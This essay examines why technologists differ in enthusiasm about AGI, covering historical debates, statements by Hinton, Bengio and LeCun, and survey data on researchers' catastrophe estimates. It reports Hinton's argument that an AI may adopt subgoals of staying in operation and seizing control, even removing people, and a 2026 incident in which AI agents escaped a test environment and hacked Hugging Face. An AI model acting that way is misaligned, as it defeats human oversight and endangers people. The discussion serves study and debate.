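# Why scientifically minded technologists differ in their enthusiasm for the future

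## The disagreement and what would count as explaining it

Many scientists, engineers, company founders and writers trust science as the best guide to how the world works and believe that technology can change human life as much as farming or industry did. People usually call inventions on that scale transformative technology. The leading candidate today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

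People who hold those two views do not all look forward to the result. Some want it as soon as possible. Others, who often know as much about the technology and expect as much of it, want it to come more slowly or not at all. They differ in enthusiasm, which here means how far a person welcomes a coming technology and wants it soon. This is separate from how powerful they expect the technology to be. A person may be cheerful about AI while expecting little from it, or may dread it because they expect a great deal.

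People have tried to explain the disagreement by differences in what science fiction technologists read, their temperament, how they perceive danger, what they believe and how they reason, and how much risk they will accept for a benefit.

### Haldane and Russell

The split is at least a century old. J. B. S. Haldane (1924), who taught biochemistry at Cambridge, expanded a talk he had given there into *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a forecast of what science would do to ordinary life. He thought that in four hundred years England might run on windmills and store the surplus energy from windy days as liquid hydrogen. Sugar and starch would be about as cheap as sawdust within a century, and a complete synthetic diet would make farming a luxury in roughly 120 years. Medicine would abolish disease and make death an event like sleep. The boldest passage is a mock essay by an undergraduate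 living 150 years later. It describes how scientists produced the first child grown outside the womb in 1951, by a process Haldane called ectogenesis. By the essayist's day, women bear fewer than a third of the country's children.

Haldane recognized the dangers. His book opens on a battlefield of 1915, where the men seem less important than the smoke of the shells, and he wondered whether a new star he had seen from India was the wreck of a world whose inhabitants had run too successful an experiment. He granted that nobody could tell whether humanity would survive its new powers. He was hopeful because he thought applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people can no longer bear it. They then end an evil that prophets and poets had failed to end. His main example was war, which chemists and engineers had made so destructive that governments founded the League of Nations. He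 thought it might take another world war or two to convert the majority to a world state. If such a war ruined the chance, humanity would have to wait a couple of thousand years for the next one, which he considered a negligible delay on a geological timescale. So he welcomed any development that left moral progress as the only alternative to destruction, however horrible the pressure. He added that nobody can keep up so long a view of history for more than short periods.

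The philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell (1924) answered Haldane in *Icarus or The Future of Science*. He did not dispute the science, and he left the future of biology out of his book partly because he thought Haldane had treated it admirably. But he doubted that anyone would use the discoveries to make people happy. He wrote that long experience of statesmen and governments made him fear that science would be used to promote the power of dominant groups.

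Russell starts from the claim that science gives people more power to satisfy their desires without changing those desires. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, and their descendants, domestic dogs, overeat when their owners let them. Humans have likewise kept their instincts for power and rivalry in a world of machines, and so they fight too much. Industry frees workers from producing necessities, and rival nations then employ them as soldiers, munitions makers and teachers of patriotism. The telegraph, the railway and the cheap newspaper also let a few people at the centre direct everyone else. Each invention therefore strengthens whoever already rules, and Russell judged the purposes of the rulers of his day to be mainly evil.

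Haldane and Russell come closest to agreement on the control of emotion. Both expected physiologists to learn how to alter character through the glands. Haldane thought this might let people govern their passions by something better than fasting and flagellation, and let doctors treat perverted instincts that then led to prison. Russell imagined a state using it to give the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. He thought reformers repeatedly make the mistake of picturing their reform in the hands of people like themselves, when the average official will run it. Both men also expected a world government. Haldane thought revulsion against war would bring it about, while Russell thought one group would impose it by force, cruelly at first. In his last sentence, Russell wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

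### Two later quarrels

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. Joy, who had cofounded the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. Kurzweil was forecasting machines more intelligent than people, and Joy was frightened because he took the forecasts seriously. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research on technologies that could copy themselves. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported that Joy also challenged other technologists to weigh the morality of their work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

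The other quarrel continues. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three without deep concerns about AI's risks.

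Hinton told Kennedy (2026) in November that he sees "a significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity (*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*), and he wants to slow development down. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) collects remarks from two months earlier, in which he explained how this might happen. He said that an AI given almost any task will work out subgoals that help it finish, such as staying in operation and taking control, and that people may stand in the way of those subgoals. For example, a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that it should get rid of people. A really smart one would see that whoever gave the instruction wanted a better world for people to live in, but Hinton thinks this helps only if the system's main concern is human well-being, and at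 present its main concern is the task. He still expects immense benefits from AI, for instance in medicine.

Bengio goes further and wants companies, governments and the laboratories' own staff to stop building ever more capable systems. In the same interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls himself "an optimist by nature" and thinks the danger might push humanity into a much better world with no war and stronger democracies. Haldane reasoned similarly about weapons but favored pressing on.

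LeCun does not share these worries. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini reports that LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed test environments and considered the incident entirely preventable. In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that progress will come gradually and in many separate fields, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

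Much of this calm comes from a low opinion of present systems. LeCun considers large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, a dead end, and he left Meta to build an alternative called "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He told the French magazine *Le Point* that AI smarter than people is still far off and that only a small share of tasks can be automated today, according to Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*. He kept his view after an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most teenagers learn to drive in about twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks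 Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes another user, who replied that driverless cars better than human drivers already carry paying passengers.

### Four questions

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are poor labels for these people, because an attitude to a coming technology depends on the answers to at least four questions:

1. How powerful will the technology be?
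2. How likely is it to end in disaster?
3. How good would success be?
4. How much danger is acceptable for the sake of that success?

LeCun and Hinton disagree on the first two questions, and LeCun's answer to the second relies on his answer to the first, because he thinks a system that cannot understand the physical world is unlikely to conquer it. He considers the chance of extinction negligible, and nothing in his statements suggests that he would accept a larger risk than Hinton would. Haldane and Russell mostly agreed on the first question. They disagreed about what rulers would do with the power, which affects both the chance of disaster and how good the world would be without one. Haldane's remark about a negligible two thousand years belongs under the fourth question. Kurzweil's claim that the developments were inevitable fits under none of the four, since it concerns whether anybody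 could stop them, and a person can think a development is inevitable without welcoming it.

People can agree on three of the questions and still differ in attitude. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Tom, both expect AGI within ten years. Both put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers) at 5 per cent, and both believe it will end most disease and poverty if all goes well. But they differ in their risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still go ahead. Ana's is 10 per cent and Tom's is 1 per cent, so she wants AGI soon and he wants it postponed.

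New evidence about AI would reconcile Ana and Tom only if it moved their shared estimate above 10 per cent, where both would refuse, or to 1 per cent or less, where both would proceed. Between those figures, they could discuss the technical facts for years and still want opposite things. By contrast, a demonstration that settled what present systems can do would bear directly on the dispute between LeCun and Hinton. An explanation of somebody's enthusiasm therefore has to specify which of the four answers it explains. A fearful temperament might raise a person's estimate of the danger, reduce the danger they will accept, or do both, and researchers could not distinguish these possibilities with a survey whose only question was "Are you optimistic about AI?"

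### Causes and reasons

A cause of a belief is whatever led someone to hold it, while a reason for it is something that counts in favour of its being true. A woman may think a bridge is unsafe because her uncle once fell from one, or because an inspector found rust in the cables. Either could explain her belief, but only the rust gives other people a reason to avoid the bridge.

Participants in the AI dispute often respond to their opponents' arguments by explaining what causes people to hold them. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, regards "superintelligence" as a term from science fiction. In Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), he attributes the fears inside AI companies to the employees' age and surroundings. He says they are 25 and naive, many come from the humanities, and they live among people for whom such talk is commonplace. In the interview with Forlini,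 LeCun speaks of "paranoia" and of people with an agenda to push. Either account may be right about some employees. But neither answers Hinton's argument about subgoals, whose soundness doesn't depend on who repeats it, and Jordan's description plainly does not fit Hinton or Bengio. A critic could just as easily attribute LeCun's calm to his having founded a company on the bet that his rivals' technology leads nowhere, but would still have to answer his point about leaky test environments.

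Knowing what caused a belief can help in judging it. If Jordan's young employees would have come to fear AI whatever the facts were, the number who fear it is poor evidence that it is dangerous, and an outsider should consider their arguments instead. The cause of their fear does not affect how dangerous AI is.

The same experience can be both a cause of someone's view and a reason for it. Russell's long experience of statesmen helped to make him a sceptic, and it was also evidence about how statesmen behave. He also recorded a case in which his temperament and his argument conflicted. He leaned by temperament towards anarchism but concluded that an industrial world needed a great deal more organisation. Bengio, speaking to CBS News, gives a cause for his own earlier confidence when he says that, like most people, he was focused on the good side of his work. But he gives reasons, including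 the Hugging Face break-in, for expecting trouble sooner than he used to.

Many proposed explanations fail because they cite a cause that both camps share, which cannot alone explain the difference between them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all spent decades on neural networks and won the same prize for it, so deep knowledge of neural networks does not by itself make a person fear or welcome AI. Haldane and Russell both wrote soon after the First World War, and each built his case on it.

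The statistical version of the test uses variance explained, the share of the differences between people that a factor accounts for. If every member of a group has a trait to the same degree, the trait accounts for none of the differences within the group, though it may still explain how the group differs from everyone else. Suppose all AI researchers had read the same novels about thinking machines. The novels might explain why these people went into AI, or why they take superintelligence seriously when their neighbours do not, without explaining why some of them are more enthusiastic about the future than others.

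A shared cause can still help explain the disagreement in two ways. People may have been exposed to different amounts of it, as when one researcher has read three such novels and another three hundred. Or it may affect people differently, as the same heat softens wax and hardens clay. In the second case, a full explanation also has to identify the differences between people that make them respond differently.

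Three laureates are enough to refute the claim that expertise alone produces fear, but not to show what made two of them afraid. The three also differ in employer, country and personality, and in many ways nobody has recorded. Separating those influences requires large groups of people who have all answered the same questions.

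## What surveys of scientists show about optimism on AI

Several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers about AI. Most respondents expect more good than harm from it, and many of them also think a catastrophe is possible. The figures depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

### Researchers and the public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, run by a team at University College London. The team emailed 99,516 researchers, picked at random from those who had written AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies from people working in 92 countries. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations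 and 81 per cent were men.

In the London team's survey, 87 per cent of researchers said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures for the UK public were 57 and 28 per cent. The comparison is rough because the researchers were a global sample, though the London team found that those based in the UK answered much like the rest. Another 15 per cent of the public gave neither answer, against 4 per cent of the researchers. Excluding these people changes the figures to 91 per cent of researchers and 67 per cent of the public, and narrows the gap from 30 points to 24. The 87 per cent also includes researchers who think AI's good and bad effects cancel out, so it overstates how many are enthusiastic.

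The researchers' greater optimism seems to come from expecting more benefits, since they recognise much the same harms as the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, while 36 per cent of the public expected none. When both groups picked possible harms from a list, the top three for each were disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

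Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) measured perceived risks and perceived benefits separately, in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists and a comparison survey of the public. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
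| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be simply positive about AI, but twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. Ambivalent scientists expect AI to matter enormously, and whether they want it soon may depend on how much danger they will accept. A single scale from pessimist to optimist would put them in the middle, alongside people with no feelings about AI.

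The Pew Research Center (2025) also compared the views of 1,013 experts with those of the American public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. So an optimistic expert may still want rules that slow AI down.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, surveyed 475 people for a panel that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 per cent of them came from academia and 53 per cent from North America. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.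 The first answer is a forecast of what the technology can do and does not measure enthusiasm. The second is closer to a measure of enthusiasm, but respondents had to choose between two goals when many people want both.

### The chance of catastrophe

None of those surveys produced a probability of disaster, but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers for one since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied.

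Many of the questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. In the combined forecast, such machines had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible by 2047. Respondents then assumed that these machines would exist some day and divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good", with people flourishing as never before, to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example.

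Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists (48 per cent) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Most respondents therefore put some weight on both extremes.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Here are the results of all four questions:

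| What the question covered | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues came close to measuring enthusiasm when they asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed, and 39 per cent somewhat or much faster progress. If the people who got this question resembled the other respondents, at least 29 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones but did not prefer faster progress, so it would be badly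 wrong to count all of the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely as "accelerationists".

Researchers have become less hopeful since the first round in 2016, when the median chance they gave an extremely good outcome was 20 per cent. In 2022 and 2023 it was 10 per cent. The median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 per cent throughout, but AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least an even chance rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. The average probability of extremely bad outcomes then fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, so pessimism has not risen steadily.

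AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts was still describing the results as "coming soon".

The technology has changed a great deal since those surveys, and the newer evidence on opinion is more limited. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, in Romanian, reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The survey also found that 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Almost two thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that an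 AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Nearly 40 per cent of the Cybernews respondents wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, well above the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023. But the 2023 question asked which speed would make people most hopeful, and the newer survey's sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten points even if it is perfectly random. More researchers probably want a slowdown now than in 2023, but these figures don't show how many more.

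### Why 3 per cent and 5 per cent do not conflict

The London team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Karanam, the team's main coder, read thousands of answers and sorted them into categories by hand. The leading worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam called this a clear corrective to media hype.

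The 3 per cent is a share of people, while AI Impacts' 5 per cent is the median probability that researchers gave. Because the figures measure different things, comparing them does not show that the surveys agree or that one is wrong.

The London question can give the same result for groups with very different views on extinction. Suppose that 100 researchers all think AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and a 95 per cent chance of flooding elections with misinformation. Most of them might well name misinformation as their main worry, since it is almost certain and has already begun. If 97 did so and 3 named extinction, the London figure would be 3 per cent and the AI Impacts median would be 5 per cent, though nobody had contradicted themselves. If instead 97 thought extinction impossible and 3 feared it above all else, the London figure would still be 3 per cent, but the AI Impacts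 median would be zero.

AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked first, and 86 per cent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI whose badly set goals lead to catastrophe ranked seventh. The two teams therefore broadly agree on the order of researchers' worries but disagree about which number should inform the public.

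The 3.4 per cent also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They put 4.0 per cent of the answers in a separate category, "alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI will share human values or stay under human control. Another 2.0 per cent went under "advanced AI", 1.6 per cent under unspecified "safety" and 1.0 per cent under "disempowerment". Together with existential risk, these come to 12 per cent at most, since the coders could put one answer in up to three categories. Some of these respondents surely weren't thinking of a catastrophe. A researcher who fears "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with an AI of unknown aims might have in mind extinction or something more ordinary, such as hospital budgets. But some people who didn't use the word "extinction" share the worry, and even by the broadest count, the large majority were most worried about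 something else.

### The dispute over wording

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He mainly objected that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which many researchers doubt. He thought almost any answer given on that assumption could lead to an alarming headline.

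The objection applies to the question with five outcomes, but the three extinction questions do not contain the assumption. They are about "future AI advances", so a person who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. The median answers were 5, 10 and 5 per cent, no lower than the median for the question that Dietterich criticised. The assumption is therefore very unlikely to have produced the 5 per cent.

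Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, admits that it is unclear which disasters respondents have in mind. The questions combine literal extinction with "disempowerment", and some respondents wrote in other disasters. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. A headline about a 5 per cent chance that AI "wipes out humanity" therefore overstates the researchers' answers.

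O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for forecasts hides the field's diversity and uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They preferred to let people say what bothered them.

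There is good evidence that researchers' forecasts are unreliable. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Forecasts also changed with the form of the question. Researchers put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when Grace and colleagues asked when it would reach given probabilities, and 34 years away when they asked how likely it was by given years.

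The answers about extinction are similarly odd. The median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction was 5 per cent, but the median for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI was 10 per cent. The second is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because different people answered the two questions and people tend to give round numbers. The share who answered 10 per cent or more was 47 per cent for the broader question and 51 per cent for the narrower one, and that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

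The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* (in Swedish) reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the likelihood between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought far too little was known to make an estimate.

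Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, and the 2023 paper warns that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. She gives two reasons for surveying them anyway. First, the survey refutes an old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true. Second, every AI policy depends on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

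She also answers the suspicion that people write "5 per cent" when they mean something tiny. She argues that a person who believes the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is persuasive for the median, though she mentions one experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people gave far lower figures after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning.

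Grace's defence works for a modest conclusion. The survey is decent evidence that most of the researchers who replied do not consider the chance of catastrophe negligible, which is what matters for explaining their attitudes, but it is poor evidence that the chance is 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20. The London wording is a better guide to what researchers think about day to day, but it is also slanted, because asking what worries somebody most presumes that something does and leaves out their other worries. Only 1.4 per cent said that nothing worried them.

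### Who replies

Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 replies they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. AI Impacts got 15 per cent. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, though the analysis suggests that about 10 per cent is normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

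A low response rate distorts a survey's results only when people's opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and that 30 per cent of the very worried reply but only 10 per cent of the others do. The survey will collect 30 replies from very worried researchers and 90 from the others. Very worried researchers will then make up a quarter of the replies, although they are only a tenth of the whole group.

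AI Impacts took several steps to guard against this. It paid most respondents, typically $50, and sent repeated reminders. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who cared about extinction had no special reason to open it. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit at the extinction questions. The best test was to look separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They were unlikely to have joined out of fear, and their median estimate was also 5 per cent.

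The opposite problem is that people who find such questions silly may stay away, as Dietterich did. Grace thinks they are few, but her evidence is a tiny informal poll and a handful of comments. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored Grace's invitation for a different reason. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people, who get fewer emails. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

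Grace and colleagues mention a separate 2019 survey, in which Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences about the five outcomes. About 20 per cent replied (524 of 2,652), and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. The AI Impacts figure may therefore be somewhat high for its time, but the typical researcher's answer was a few per cent in all three surveys.

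The London survey is less protected against nonresponse bias. The team offered no payment and reports no comparison between those who replied and those who did not, although it assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. The 87 per cent could therefore in principle be inaccurate, but a large error seems unlikely, if only because other surveys have had broadly similar results. A 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues also cite, found 72 per cent somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up and 17 per cent pessimistic.

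Distortions are much larger when people join a group because of their views. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of an AI Impacts question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The changed wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys probably account for some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

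In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The answers ranged from 5 per cent, which was the typical answer among researchers in 2023, to 95 per cent.

These leaders know the arguments about AI risk better than most researchers, and may be more worried because the arguments are good. But people who study the arguments and find them weak rarely make a career of AI safety, and don't get invited to the summit. This is a selection effect, a pattern caused by who joins a group rather than by what happens to them there. The gap between 5 and 25 per cent would exist even if nobody had changed their mind by working on safety, so it can't show how much of the leaders' concern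 comes from knowing more.

The leaders also estimated when there would be a 50 per cent chance that AGI exists, which they defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median date was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6 per cent of the variation in their risk estimates.

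### Belief that AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether people agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", without defining AGI. Of those asked, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to say that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5 per cent of those who agreed and 1 per cent of those who disagreed.

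The two findings may be about different people, since someone who fears that AI will end humanity would hardly want it as quickly as possible. If the sample is scaled up, slightly more than 2,000 respondents thought AGI inevitable. Five per cent of them, about 100 people, had that fear. The other 2,000 or so named another worry, and they could account for all the extra support for speed. In that case, believing AGI inevitable would make a few people more afraid of extinction and many more people eager for faster development.

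This makes sense if believing in AGI affects how much people think is at stake. Somebody who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to try to speed its arrival or to fear it, and 10 per cent of the disbelievers named hype as their main worry, against 2 per cent of the believers. Somebody who is sure that AGI is coming still has to decide whether that is good news.

Alternatively, the same people may hold both views. A researcher might fear misaligned AI and still want rapid progress, because she thinks AI will cure diseases or because she wants careful developers to build advanced AI before careless ones do. The published figures give each group's answers to each question separately, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The team would have to report how many of the believers who fear existential risk also want rapid progress.

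It is also unclear whether the belief came first, because people who are already excited about AI may come to think AGI is inevitable because they like the idea. Asking whether AGI is inevitable is also an awkward way to measure how powerful people expect AI to be, since a person can be certain that AGI will arrive in 200 years and not care very much.

### Gender and employer

In the London survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their main worry, against 4 per cent of men. Women were also more emphatic that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, though almost everybody agreed. These answers show a difference in what people worry about, but they don't show that women in AI are gloomier overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to reply, but since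 women were around a tenth of the people invited, their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much.

Women named bias at twice the rate of men, but 92 per cent of women named something else. Given the proportions in the sample, gender accounts for roughly half of 1 per cent of the variation in who named bias, leaving almost all the differences between individual researchers unexplained. This measure always gives small figures for rare answers, so it understates the contrast a little.

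In the AI Impacts data, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence considerably sooner than those with one from North America. AI Impacts reports that they also gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. This group replied less often than average, so a representative sample would probably have shown slightly more worry.

Researchers' views depend less on their employers than the public argument about AI companies might suggest. Industry researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They named hype more often as their main worry (7 per cent against 4) and jobs slightly more often (9 against 7), while hardly any named the environment. But the share who named existential risk was about 3 per cent in both universities and industry, according to Karanam. Similar shares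 of academics (47 per cent) and industry researchers (43 per cent) thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work. In 2023, AI Impacts found that median estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment were at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia.

"Industry", however, includes people who apply AI at banks and carmakers as well as the much smaller number who build the most advanced systems, and none of these surveys reports the builders separately. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build such systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asks the US government to support an international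 effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Signatures can't replace a survey, because they don't show what the colleagues who didn't sign think. The statement is also compatible with considerable enthusiasm. Its first sentence is about the "dramatically better future" that AI could help create, and its signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which someone could want while hoping never to use it.

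## How science fiction enters scientific careers and projects

Gender and employer account for little of the disagreement among AI researchers. Another popular explanation is the science fiction that scientists and engineers read and watched when they were young. Science fiction might draw people into science, suggest things to build, supply scenarios and words for thinking about the future, or give a community shared stories. Only some of these effects could make one researcher more enthusiastic about the future than another.

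Much of the evidence is anecdotal, as Philipp Jordan complained in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), which outlines a dissertation on the subject.

### Twenty AI researchers and their books

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, tried to be more systematic. They interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature plays six roles in the field. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

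| Role of literature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface, though it did not give them their research ideas. A researcher who works on computers and emotion said that Agatha Christie's books helped her understand people. |
| Career choice | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one interviewee want to be a real-life Susan Calvin, the robot expert who appears in them. |
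| Community formation | Two communal areas at a major AI research centre bear the names of Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. |
| Science communication | Researchers have to deal with *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars* when they talk to the public, if only to explain how real AI differs. |
| Ethical thinking | Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped one researcher think about minds. Another mentioned Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. |
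| Picturing future societies | Interviewees mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists as a model for life without work. |

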